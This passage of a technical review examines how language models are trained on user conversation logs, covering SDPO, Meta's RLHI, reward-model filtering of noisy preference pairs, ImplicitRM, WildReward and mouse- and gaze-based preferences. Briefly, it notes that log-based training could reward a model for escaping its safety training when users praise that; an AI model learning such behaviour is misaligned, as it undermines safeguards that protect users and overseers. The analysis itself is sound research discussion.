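| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, before DPO | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

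IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, and the hard prompts cover mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark. Qwen3-4B had the largest gain in the table, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, about an eighth of its score there. The researchers suggest that smaller models are less reliable at working out what a follow-up implies about the earlier reply. Some of the Olmo gains are too small to mean much. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a change of 0.2 points corresponds to a single prompt.

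WildFeedback contains conversations that GPT-4 had selected for signs of feedback. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of random WildChat conversations, the AlpacaEval gain fell from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the score on hard prompts dropped from 14.0 to 13.4. SDPO can therefore learn from an unsorted log, but it improved results on hard prompts only when trained on the selected conversations.

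SDPO can't be ranked against DPO or KTO because neither was run on the same conversations. SDPO also can't tell a fair correction from a harmful one. If a user praises a model for escaping its safety training, the model may rate its compliant words more highly in hindsight. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that the hint include principles for interpreting feedback.

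They had more success with simulated users who each had a fixed taste. Qwen3-4B learned to write short, casual summaries for one such user, and after 50 interactions it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge. A model trained for one user avoids part of the hidden-information problem, because a preference the user expresses today will often apply to their next request. In a shared model, one person's request for formality also affects the emails written for everyone else.

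### Where the gains come from

Old replies have mostly been poor examples to learn from, even when users liked them. SPIN used satisfying replies as the chosen responses and lowered both Qwen2.5 models' WildBench scores by about 11 points. As a check on SDPO, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in WildFeedback, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. A user in 2023 could be satisfied with an answer that a newer model would easily surpass. The exception is Mistral trained with KTO, and Mistral started out weaker than the models in the log. A company that often retrained on replies from its current model should have less trouble with outdated replies.

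The methods that improved already capable models used new responses, or used the old reply only as something to avoid or to score again. WildFeedback, DRIFT and SDPO also use what the user objected to, while KTO uses only whether the user was pleased. Using the complaint doesn't fully explain their success, because the rewrites in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the chosen responses in iterative DPO also drew on it and could leave a model worse than before. SDPO may be safer because it adjusts the probabilities of individual words without treating a complete response to a different request as the right answer. Nobody has tested this by running SDPO and guided rewrites on the same model and log.

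The choice of benchmark can also change whether training appears to help. The same rewrites that helped Vicuna on MT-Bench hurt it on WildBench, even though WildBench's questions come from the same source as some of the training data. With the full set of pairs, DRIFT's larger model gained 8.7 points in AlpacaEval win rate before the correction for length, but only 1.4 after it. In all four lines of work, the main evidence of better answers comes from language model judges. No new users talked to the trained models, so it is unknown whether users would have complained less.

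## Why is a reward model put between the log and the optimiser?

DRIFT and SDPO train on a log without a reward model. Other pipelines include one, which developers use for three jobs. Suppose a guided rewrite for the user with the broken boiler has produced a pair in which the formal letter is the rejected response and a short, friendly message is the chosen one.

- **Dropping pairs.** The developer scores both responses and discards the pair if the short message scores lower than the letter.
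- **Relabelling pairs.** The developer keeps the pair but swaps the labels if the letter scores higher, so the policy learns to prefer the letter.
- **Ranking fresh samples.** The developer ignores the complaint, has the policy write several new messages, and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest.

The user keeps some influence only if the developer keeps just the pairs on which the log and the reward model agree. If the developer instead relabels every disagreement, every pair ends up with the reward model's label, because the other pairs already had it. Relabelling can be much narrower. Peng and colleagues, for example, corrected only the complaints about justified refusals.

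### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose 70% of the mined pairs are labelled correctly, and a reward model picks the better response 80% of the time, with errors independent of the log's. Out of 100 pairs, the log and the reward model are both correct on about 56 (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong on about 6 (0.3 × 0.2). Keeping only the pairs where they agree leaves 62, of which 90% are labelled correctly. The 38 discarded pairs include 14 that were labelled correctly.

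Losing those 14 is worthwhile because wrong labels do more harm than missing ones. Noisy data must be an estimated $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as large as clean data to be equally useful for training, so the original 100 pairs are worth about 16 clean ones, and the 62 that remain are worth about 40.

| Treatment of 100 mined pairs | Pairs left | Right labels | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
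| None | 100 | 70% | 16 |
| Drop disagreements, independent errors | 62 | 90% | 40 |
| Relabel disagreements, independent errors | 100 | 80% | 36 |
| Drop disagreements, reward model accepts half of the wrong pairs | 71 | 79% | 24 |

DPO benefits in particular because it gives flipped pairs extra weight. Once the policy favours the better responses by a margin of 2, flipped pairs account for 76% of the total gradient weight at the unfiltered flip rate of 30%, and 44% after the independent filter.

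The last row of the table shows how much depends on independence. If $a$ is the share of pairs with the right label, and the filter keeps a share $t$ of the right pairs and $f$ of the wrong ones, then after filtering

$$\frac{\text{right pairs}}{\text{wrong pairs}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{t}{f}$$

Filtering with an independent reward model that is right 80% of the time multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong pairs by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the model accepts 80% of the correct pairs but also half of the wrong ones, it multiplies the ratio by only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If it accepts a smaller share of the correct pairs ($t$) than of the wrong pairs ($f$), filtering makes the labels worse.

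Some errors in a log should be close to independent of a reward model's errors. For example, a detector may misclassify a user's change of subject as a complaint, but an ordinary reward model does not take that message as input. Other errors are likely to coincide, as when a revised reply is longer and more polished but misses the user's point. The before-and-after method labels that reply as better, and a reward model that favours polish will also score it higher.

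### Meta's RLHI

Jin and colleagues published RLHI in September 2025. One version of the method uses a reward model to drop pairs, and the other uses it to rank new samples. Both start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and conversations from WildChat. The researchers kept users with 3 to 100 conversations, reasoning that heavier users were often running programs. They used a language model to pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback.

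In the version with guided rewrites, a ready-made reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores Llama's original reply and its rewrite. The reward model's input includes the persona that summarises the user's preferences. A pair has to pass two filters:

1. The rewrite must score at least as high as the original.
2. The pair must look like a good one by three thresholds: the original must have a length of at least 1,878 and a reward of at least −1, and the rewrite must lead it by no more than 1.

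DPO then trains the policy on the surviving pairs, with the persona in the prompt.

The thresholds reject a rewrite that is too much of an improvement, because a large gap between the two responses counts against the prompt. They follow *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which judges a prompt by the responses it produces. The method assumes that a vague or garbled prompt leads a model to guess, so its responses vary widely and the worst of them are short and poor.

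Together, the two filters keep only rewrites that lead by between 0 and 1. If Athene's scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives these rewrites a 50% to 73% chance of being better, which is weak support for the surviving labels. The paper doesn't discuss this. If user labels are 70% right and the scores are independent and well calibrated, between 70% and 86% of the surviving labels would be right, below the 90% in the simple calculation.

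The thresholds also exclude the boiler pair, however good the rewrite is, because a 200-word letter is too short whether the minimum length is measured in characters or tokens.

The version that ranks fresh samples also relies on Athene's scores, and it keeps sampling and ranking new responses as the policy changes during training. The table compares both versions with controls. The UserEval and personalisation figures are win rates against ChatGPT's original replies, judged by OpenAI's o3, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

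| Training | UserEval | Personalisation | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 38.2 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Guided rewrites | 52.0 | 54.6 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Ranked samples, no persona | 47.9 | 52.7 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Ranked samples, persona | 51.3 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

On the general benchmarks, ranking fresh samples did far better than using complaints, although ranking also had the advantage of continually generating new responses, while the rewrites were fixed in advance. On UserEval the two were about equal. The complaint itself added 5.7 points on UserEval and about one point or less on the general benchmarks.

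Guided rewrites raised the win rate from 36.3% to 57.0% even on opening requests, before the user had complained about anything. Jin and colleagues also found that training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. In a separate test, simulated users only pointed to the first wrong step in a mathematics solution, and guided rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

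### Removing the filters

Jin and colleagues also trained on unfiltered guided rewrites and evaluated the result in two ways. The user-based evaluation, UserEval, covers 100 WildChat users with at least ten conversations each. The researchers held back each user's last five conversations. o3 summarised the user's tastes from the earlier conversations, then decided at every turn of the held-back ones which answer that user would prefer. The standard evaluation averages the length-corrected AlpacaEval score and the Arena-Hard score, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

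| Guided rewrites | User-based evaluation | Standard evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Without filtering | +2.5 | +3.3 |
| With filtering | +23.4 | +17.7 |

The main results imply slightly different gains of 19.5 points on UserEval (22.4 with a persona in the prompt) and 22.1 on the standard average. The discrepancy is small compared with the effect of filtering, and that effect is the strongest direct evidence for putting a reward model between a real log and DPO.

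The experiment doesn't show which filter was responsible, because the unfiltered run left out both. There are reasons to think that the thresholds accounted for much of the difference, even though only the other filter, the requirement that the rewrite beat the original, checks the label.

In one control, Llama wrote new answers without reading the user's complaint. This run reportedly followed the same pipeline, so it presumably used the same filters. It gained 13.8 points on UserEval, several times the gain from unfiltered rewrites that used the complaint. Choosing the right pairs therefore seems to have mattered more than knowing what the user had objected to.

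Yu and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. They had the same Llama model answer 20,000 opening requests from WildChat and let a reward model rank the answers, so the pairs contained no user labels that could be wrong. Keeping only 4,538 of the pairs still raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 48.4 to 57.8 and the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 43.1. The average gain was 7.3 points, about half of the 14.4 points that filtering added to the standard evaluation of RLHI. This comparison is rough because the two studies trained on different pairs.

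The size of the effect may also be specific to RLHI's data, in which Llama replies replaced ChatGPT's, so some of the users' complaints don't apply to them. A rewrite that corrects a fault the reply doesn't have can easily be worse than the original, and the first filter would catch many of these. A company training on the replies its users saw would have fewer such pairs to remove, and might gain less from filtering.

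### What other filters select

Yu and colleagues checked what each of their thresholds removes. They had GPT-4 rate prompt quality, and they counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined to answer it in any of three attempts.

| Filter | Low-quality prompts left | Unsafe prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 12.3% |
| Reward of the rejected response | 7.9% | 0.04% |
| Length of the rejected response | 14.5% | 0.02% |
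| Gap between the two rewards | 26.5% | 8.1% |
| All three | 0% | 0% |

The length threshold needs no reward model, yet it removed over half of the low-quality prompts and nearly all of the unsafe ones. Refusals are short, so a minimum length excludes most pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal. This is useful for a log because users often complain about justified refusals. But it also removes any pairs that could have taught the policy when to refuse, so the policy has to learn that from other data.

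An older method uses the reward model to check the quality of the chosen response rather than whether the label is correct. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) have the policy write a new response to each prompt at the start of every pass through the data. If the reward model scores the new response higher than the chosen one, they permanently discard the pair. They argue that a poor chosen response does more damage than a good rejected one, because making a poor response more likely takes probability away from all the good responses, while making one good response less likely still leaves the policy many others.

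The method improved on plain DPO in tests on curated data, with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In principle, it also suits logs well, because it would discard most of the outdated replies, which held SPIN back, as soon as the policy could produce better ones.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) scored every pair in five public DPO datasets with a reward model, FsfairX. In four of the datasets, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. The paper treats the disagreements as signs of misaligned labels, but a fallible reward model would produce many of them anyway. If 90% of the labels were right and the reward model were right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the two would agree on 74% of pairs.

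They then built a new dataset from the five by keeping pairs with a well-written prompt and a chosen response that scored fairly high and outscored the rejected one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on it averaged 54.2 across 14 benchmarks, hardly better than the 54.0 it averaged with TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. Its scores for instruction following, competition mathematics and programming all fell.

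The filter had changed the mix of tasks in the data. Requests for information made up 48.6% of TuluDPO but 28.5% of the filtered data, and reasoning tasks fell from 19.0% to 5.8%. Djuhera and colleagues added back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs whose prompts had narrowly failed the quality test. The average rose to 56.0. A filter that processes one pair at a time cannot detect that it is removing most of a category. A developer filtering a log, where a few kinds of request dominate, would need to check for this.

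Studies disagree about which pairs to keep. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) keeps the 40% of pairs whose responses differ most on at least one criterion, which is nearly the reverse of Yu and colleagues' preference for small gaps. It also reports that the choice of filter made almost no difference when the researchers dropped 20% or 40% of the pairs, but that results became much worse when they dropped the 90% with the smallest differences.

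Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, go further in the opposite direction. They calculate the margin for every pair using a model that has already had DPO training, and keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. Negative margins count as lowest, so the pairs most likely to be kept are those the model ranks in the opposite order to the label. On four public datasets, training on the selected pairs gave length-corrected AlpacaEval scores 0 to 2.4 points higher than training on the full data. But a random 10% came within 1.4 points of the selected pairs each time, so most of the result comes from not needing all the data.

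Qi and colleagues justify their choice by arguing from the gradient that a model learns more from pairs with a margin near zero than from pairs it already ranks correctly. They set negative margins aside as undesirable because they assume the data are well aligned. That assumption would be a serious mistake in a mined dataset. In the earlier example, the reward model's ranking contradicts the log's label for 38 of every 100 pairs, and the label is wrong in 24 of those 38. A developer who kept only those 38 pairs would raise the flip rate from 30% to 63%.

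### Whose taste survives?

The most serious objection to putting a reward model between the log and the optimiser is that its score doesn't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual preference. A filter based on that score can remove pairs of either kind. If developers filter heavily, the policy may learn the reward model's preferences on users' prompts instead of the users' own preferences.

A reward model's scores can depend heavily on whether its input includes the user's feedback. In comparisons by Liu and colleagues, who also used FsfairX, removing the user's feedback from the model's input cut the win rate of feedback-guided rewrites over fresh answers from 48% to 19% on LMSYS and from 44% to 9% on WildChat, although the responses compared were the same.

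RLHI's filter compares a rewrite with the original reply instead of a fresh answer, and the difference there is just as large. On WildChat, the rewrites outscored the original replies 84% of the time when the reward model was given the user's feedback, and 46% of the time when it wasn't. A filter built on this reward model would therefore discard 16% of the pairs with the feedback and 54% without it.

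Users with uncommon preferences would lose the most. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on two benchmarks of individual preferences, neither of which is a log. On one, a reward model trained in the ordinary way predicted the choices of users with common preferences 87.9% of the time and those of users with rare preferences 56.7% of the time. On the other, the figures were 78.8% and 31.5%, the second of which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

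With those last two figures, and log labels that are 70% right for all users, the filter keeps 61% of pairs from users with common preferences and raises their share of right labels to 90%. It keeps 43% of pairs from users with rare preferences, and their share of right labels falls to 52%. After filtering, the policy can learn almost nothing about what users with rare preferences want, though a developer who looked only at the average would see a large improvement.

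A reward model fitted to pooled preferences can't distinguish users who are divided from users who are indifferent. If half of all users insist on short answers and half on long ones, the model gives short and long answers the same score, as it would if nobody cared about length. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that such a model can't distinguish unanimous preferences from evenly split ones. That claim is too strong, because in the Bradley-Terry model a unanimous preference produces a wide gap in reward and an even split produces none.

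WildChat users are often divided over the kind of answer they want. Jin and colleagues inferred that 49.9% of users prefer expansive answers and 36.0% prefer concise ones. They also inferred that 59.8% want expert-level answers and 24.1% want answers a beginner can follow. A user's complaint is sometimes the only sign of which group they belong to.

### Can the reward model be told what the user wants?

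Adding the user's complaint to the reward model's input changes its scores a great deal, as Liu and colleagues' results show, but it isn't always right to add it. In the vegan pasta example, a reward model given the user's second message will approve a pair whose prompt gives no hint of the diet. A reward model given only the original request will probably drop the pair, which is better for a policy that serves everyone. Some of the pairs that Liu and colleagues' reward model would reject without the feedback are of this kind.

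It therefore makes sense to give the reward model the same information that the policy will have when it answers. RLHI roughly does this by giving the persona to both models. If the persona includes the fact that the user eats no animal products, the vegan recipe is a fair answer to the original request, and both models have the information needed to prefer it. However, the persona may reveal too much if the history it summarises contains the complaint that produced the pair.

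With ranked samples, adding the persona to the reward model's input raised the win rate for personalisation from 52.7% to 61.0% and the overall UserEval score by 3.4 points, with hardly any effect on the general benchmarks. Jin and colleagues didn't run the guided rewrites with a filter that lacked the persona, so it is unclear how many unusual preferences the persona keeps the filter from removing.

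Other evidence is less encouraging. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 pairs of answers written by Gemini 3 Flash. In each pair, one answer satisfied a particular user's stated interests and the other was written to avoid them. Human annotators rated both kinds highly for accuracy and relevance. Without any information about the user, the best reward models picked the right answer about three quarters of the time at most, mainly because what one person wants overlaps with what people want in general. Adding the user's raw history to a standard reward model's input made it less accurate, because it had not been trained to use such material. Athene is also a standard reward model, although a persona of up to five points is much easier to use than a raw history.

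Training a reward model on individual users doesn't reliably solve the problem either. On the benchmark where the ordinary reward model reached 31.5% for users with rare preferences, two personalised methods reached 30.9% and 33.7%, and a third reached 69.7%. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which trains a specialist model for each group of users and then combines these models into one, reached 74.5%, compared with 78.7% for users with common preferences. This narrows the gap a good deal, but the method requires information about each user's group during training, which a log doesn't record.

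A developer could also filter users rather than responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is when comparing answers and drops the least attentive 20%. In its experiments, this raised the average reward of the trained model's answers by over 10%. An attentive user with unusual tastes should pass such a filter, but the experiments don't test this because they used a single reward model to simulate every attentive user.

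### When the judge shares the filter's taste

If a reward model chooses the training pairs and a similar model judges the result, a higher score may only mean that the policy has learned what such models reward. Suppose the reward model's score for a response is the sum of three parts: how much the user would like it ($u$), a bias shared with the judge, such as one towards thoroughness ($s$), and random error ($e$). If the three parts vary independently and by the same amount, a response that scores 3 points above average will, on average, be 1 point above average on each part. The judge's score includes both $u$ and $s$, so it rises by 2 points, although the user's liking for the response rises by only 1.

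*Users as Annotators* clearly has this overlap, because it used a reward model in place of users and measured improvement with reward scores. Its results show that the filter helps recover that reward model's preferences. Ma and colleagues' benchmark has a milder version of the problem, because its most accurate judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had also generated the answers.

RLHI is better protected because Athene filtered the pairs, while models from a different developer, o3 and GPT-4 Turbo, judged the results. However, o3 summarised each user with the same prompt that produced the training personas. A policy trained to satisfy a five-point summary has an advantage when the judge uses another summary of the same kind, even if neither describes the user accurately. Models from different developers can also share a bias towards long, well-organised answers. With the persona-based reward model, the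 ranked-sample version won 83.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons before length correction and 77.9% after, so length accounted for part of its success.

Model judges are also poor at assessing personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that several small reward models, trained to predict human ratings of such answers, produced scores with a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Strong general models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well. Part of the shortfall comes from the ratings, because trained annotators agreed only moderately. The study suggests that the person an answer is meant for should ideally judge it.

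Jin and colleagues recruited ten people, who each judged 50 turns from WildChat without knowing which model had written which answer. They preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the starting model 72.6% of the time, and the model trained on ranked samples to the starting model 74.0% of the time. The gains are therefore unlikely to be purely a result of using models as judges. But the participants were judging on behalf of strangers, and the study didn't include the model trained without filters. Filtering's 20-point advantage on UserEval therefore still depends on o3's estimates of what 100 WildChat users would have liked.

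## Can the reward model itself be learned from logs?

A developer can train the reward model on the log as well, so that its scores predict how users react, instead of filtering the log with a ready-made model such as Athene.

Training a reward model on logs does not make the labels cleaner, but the model pools reactions from thousands of users and can score responses that no user has seen. The developer can also test and repair it before it affects a policy.

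An experiment at Meta suggests that a reward model can learn from noisy labels by pooling them across many pairs of responses. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs, taken from real conversations with Meta's AI characters. They trained one reward model only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another on every pair, using one randomly chosen annotator's verdict. On unanimous test pairs, the first model was right 70.9% of the time and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% for an untrained baseline.

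When the test labels were single verdicts, the improvement almost disappeared, with the model trained on random verdicts scoring 60.2% and the baseline 59.0%. Held-out labels from a log have the same weakness, because random flips pull measured accuracy towards 50%. With 30% flips, a real improvement from 70% to 80% is measured as one from 58% to 62%. A developer can therefore train on noisy reactions, but needs a smaller, carefully checked set for testing.

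### Separating liking from copying

ImplicitRM is a method for training a reward model on actions such as copying. Wang and colleagues built it on the equation $Y=Y^{*}T$, which means that users copy a reply only if they like it and are disposed to act. These two conditions divide replies into four groups, only one of which can be identified from the log.

| Group | User liked the reply | User inclined to copy | Log entry |
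|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Not copied |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Not copied |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Not copied |

ImplicitRM trains two estimators, both small networks on top of a frozen language model. One predicts the probability $p$ that the user liked the reply, and becomes the reward model. The other predicts the probability $t$ that the user was inclined to act. If liking and willingness are independent for a given reply, the probability that the user liked an uncopied reply is

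$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

In the earlier invented log, users liked 60% of all replies. They copied half of the factual answers they liked, but only a tenth of the chat replies they liked. The formula gives a 43% chance that an uncopied factual answer was liked and a 57% chance that an uncopied chat reply was, which match the shares in that example. ImplicitRM would therefore train on each uncopied factual answer as 43% liked and 57% disliked. The 150 copied answers plus 43% of the 350 uncopied ones make 300 liked answers out of 500, which is the true number.

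A real developer knows neither $p$ nor $t$, so training alternates between guessing the groups and improving the estimators:

1. Calculate $p$ and $t$ for each reply in a batch with the current estimators.
2. Use them to calculate the probability that the reply belongs to each group.
3. Hold those probabilities fixed while updating both estimators to fit them.

Wang and colleagues prove that, if the group probabilities are correct, this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true preferences. That is a lot to assume, because calculating those probabilities requires knowing how likely users are to like each reply, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

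Copying rates alone cannot show whether the condition holds. A rate of 30% could mean that users like 60% of the replies and are willing to copy half of those, or that they like 30% and copy every one. Once the alternating update reaches either answer, it stays there. The method also treats the two estimators symmetrically, so swapping liking and willingness would fit the log equally well. Separating them requires a further assumption, such as that a table makes a reply easier to copy but no more likeable.

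Asking some of the users would also help. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. It paired 6,589 search records from about 5,400 users with the users' five-point ratings, collected through a pop-up. A user who spends over 30 seconds on a web page below the summary may be looking for something the summary left out, or may have become curious because of it. Ratings can help distinguish these cases. People who answer pop-ups may not be typical, but they can report dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, so the ratings include the negative examples that a record of copying lacks.

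### ImplicitRM on simulated users

The evidence for ImplicitRM comes from simulated feedback. Wang and colleagues took three curated datasets, split the responses into good and bad by rating, and simulated which ones users would act on. The table reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain, rather than how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

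| Dataset | Inaction counted as dislike | Best of 14 other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Most of the gain comes from no longer treating inaction as dislike, a correction that several older methods also make. It matters most when actions are rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the naive approach was about 0.65 when 10% of good responses drew an action, and 0.10 when 90% did.

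The simulated data were cleaner than a real log. Every positive action reflected real approval of the response, so no simulated user copied faulty code to test it. How likely users were to act depended on the quality of the response and not on the kind of request, so the test did not reproduce the contrast between factual questions and chat that motivates the method. The gain did not require a base model that was already a reward model, as the default, FsfairX, was. $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF also rose from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B, a general model.

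Wang and colleagues then used reward models trained on the simulated PKU-SafeRLHF feedback to train two policies with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 83.8% for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, when trained with the naive reward model, and 92.6% with ImplicitRM. On another set, WildGuardMix, the scores were 76.5% and 88.3%. The judge counted every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would have scored 100%.

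The safety result also depends on what the simulated users liked. They responded positively to safe responses, whereas Liu and colleagues found real users praising a model for answering inappropriate requests. ImplicitRM treats a positive action as proof of a good reply, so using it on logs that contain such praise could make the policy less safe.

### WildReward and real conversations

WildReward learns from users' messages in WildChat. Peng and colleagues used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They then searched the neutral messages for missed approval, and relabelled a message as positive if its meaning was close to that of a positive message within two turns. This added 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. In a check of 20 relabelled messages,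 18 of the 20 supported the relabelling. They discarded the messages that remained neutral.

Some of the labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the reply rather than the user's. When the user's message is unclear, the labelling prompt allows the model to judge the reply itself, marking a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. This may have happened often. The 29% increase implies that about 55,000 of the final 186,000 labels are positive, so negative labels outnumber them by about 2.4 to 1, compared with 17 to 1 in the researchers' initial sample of follow-up messages. Most of the positive labels are therefore probably not based on clear approval from a user.

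The four remaining levels become the numbers 1 to 4, and WildReward learns to predict whether a reply's level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its reward is

$$R(x)=1+P(y>1\mid x)+P(y>2\mid x)+P(y>3\mid x)$$

where $x$ contains the conversation so far, the request and the reply. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is 2.5. This approach, called ordinal regression, needs only one labelled reply at a time, so nobody has to construct a second response.

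Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight conventional reward models, three of which appear below. The hard subset of RM-Bench tests whether style misleads a reward model into choosing the worse answer. PPE has one part based on human preferences and another based on correct answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE, human | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
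| WildReward, 8B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| Athene, 8B | 84.8 | 51.4 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 70.1 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 54.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.2 |

WildReward beat all eight other models on the hard part of RM-Bench and on correctness. Four of the eight did better on human preferences, although WildReward might seem best placed to predict those. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about long but wrong answers, which would train a reward model to give less weight to style. Another possible reason for WildReward's wins is that it started from Qwen3, while the other models started from older ones such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Training Qwen3 on ordinary ranked pairs would have separated the two explanations.

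WildReward was also better than conventional reward models at ranking praised replies above criticised ones in 948 held-out WildChat examples. However, two of the researchers had first removed complaints that they thought reflected personal preference rather than a poor reply. The test therefore provides little evidence of whether WildReward learned the unusual tastes that an ordinary reward model filters out.

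A developer can use the gap between two scores to decide which rankings to trust. On the normal part of RM-Bench, keeping only pairs with a gap above 0.2 retained about half of them and raised accuracy to 87%.

To test WildReward in training, Peng and colleagues used it to choose the best and worst of several responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trained that model with DPO. The 20,000 prompts came from an instruction dataset, not from a log. The table shows selected results and the average over six benchmarks.

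| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| WildReward, responses fixed in advance | 33.8 | 55.4 | 58.6 |
| ArmoRM, new responses during training | 37.9 | 57.7 | 60.4 |
| WildReward, new responses during training | 41.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 |

Nearly all of the gain depended on scoring new responses as the policy changed, which a set of mined pairs cannot do. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fixed version chose from four responses per prompt and the other from eight. ArmoRM is also a fairly weak baseline, with some of the lowest scores among the eight models on human preferences and JudgeBench. Peng and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning such as GRPO, which they considered too expensive and hard to stabilise.

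### Mouse movements and gaze

Text alone may reveal little about which of two competent answers a particular person will prefer. To make the choice difficult, Chang and colleagues had paid workers ask four capable models, including DeepSeek V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about topics the workers did not know well. The full dataset has 1,336 questions from 59 workers, but the main results use the 695 cases in which a worker compared two answers side by side.

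A website recorded each worker's mouse position and estimated gaze about ten times a second. The researchers turned these records into features, such as how far into each answer the worker read and how long they spent on it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then predicted which answer the worker preferred. Workers tended to spend longer on answers they liked and to finish reading them.

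Eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters were trained with DPO on the predicted preferences. The last column shows how much DPO raised their average score, as graded by GPT-4.1 mini on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy | Gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text features and mouse | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Text features and gaze | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Text features, mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
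| The workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

With 695 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. Mouse data probably helps, but the additional 1.5 points from gaze data could easily be chance. The 64% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test pairs. Without that selection, accuracy was 60.7%. The sample of people is also narrow, since 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks.

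Only the mouse-based version nearly tripled the gain from DPO, and it was not the most accurate. The workers' stated preferences gave one of the smallest gains, although the reward model had learned to predict these same labels. Better labels therefore can't be the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues point out that each prediction comes with a level of confidence, which let them use a form of robust DPO that emphasises confident labels. The stated preferences had no confidence attached, so those runs used ordinary DPO. A fairer test would use the same loss for both.

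This kind of reward model also cannot score a response until somebody has read it. It could label pairs that a product has shown to users, but it could not score the thousands of new responses that GRPO generates.

The workers had consented to the tracking, and the researchers recorded no video and removed worker IDs before releasing the data. A commercial website could record mouse movements without its users noticing. Users would also find it harder to withhold implicit feedback than a thumbs-up, because they have to scroll to read a long answer. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their results might encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without consent.

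### Leaving doubtful labels out

ImplicitRM corrects for missing actions, and WildReward's repair deals with unfair complaints about refusals. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, offer a more general approach called SelectiveRM, which ignores labels that conflict with the reward model's scores for similar responses. It calculates a cost for matching the label of example $i$ with the prediction for example $j$:

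$$C_{ij}=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2+\ell(r_i,\hat r_j)$$

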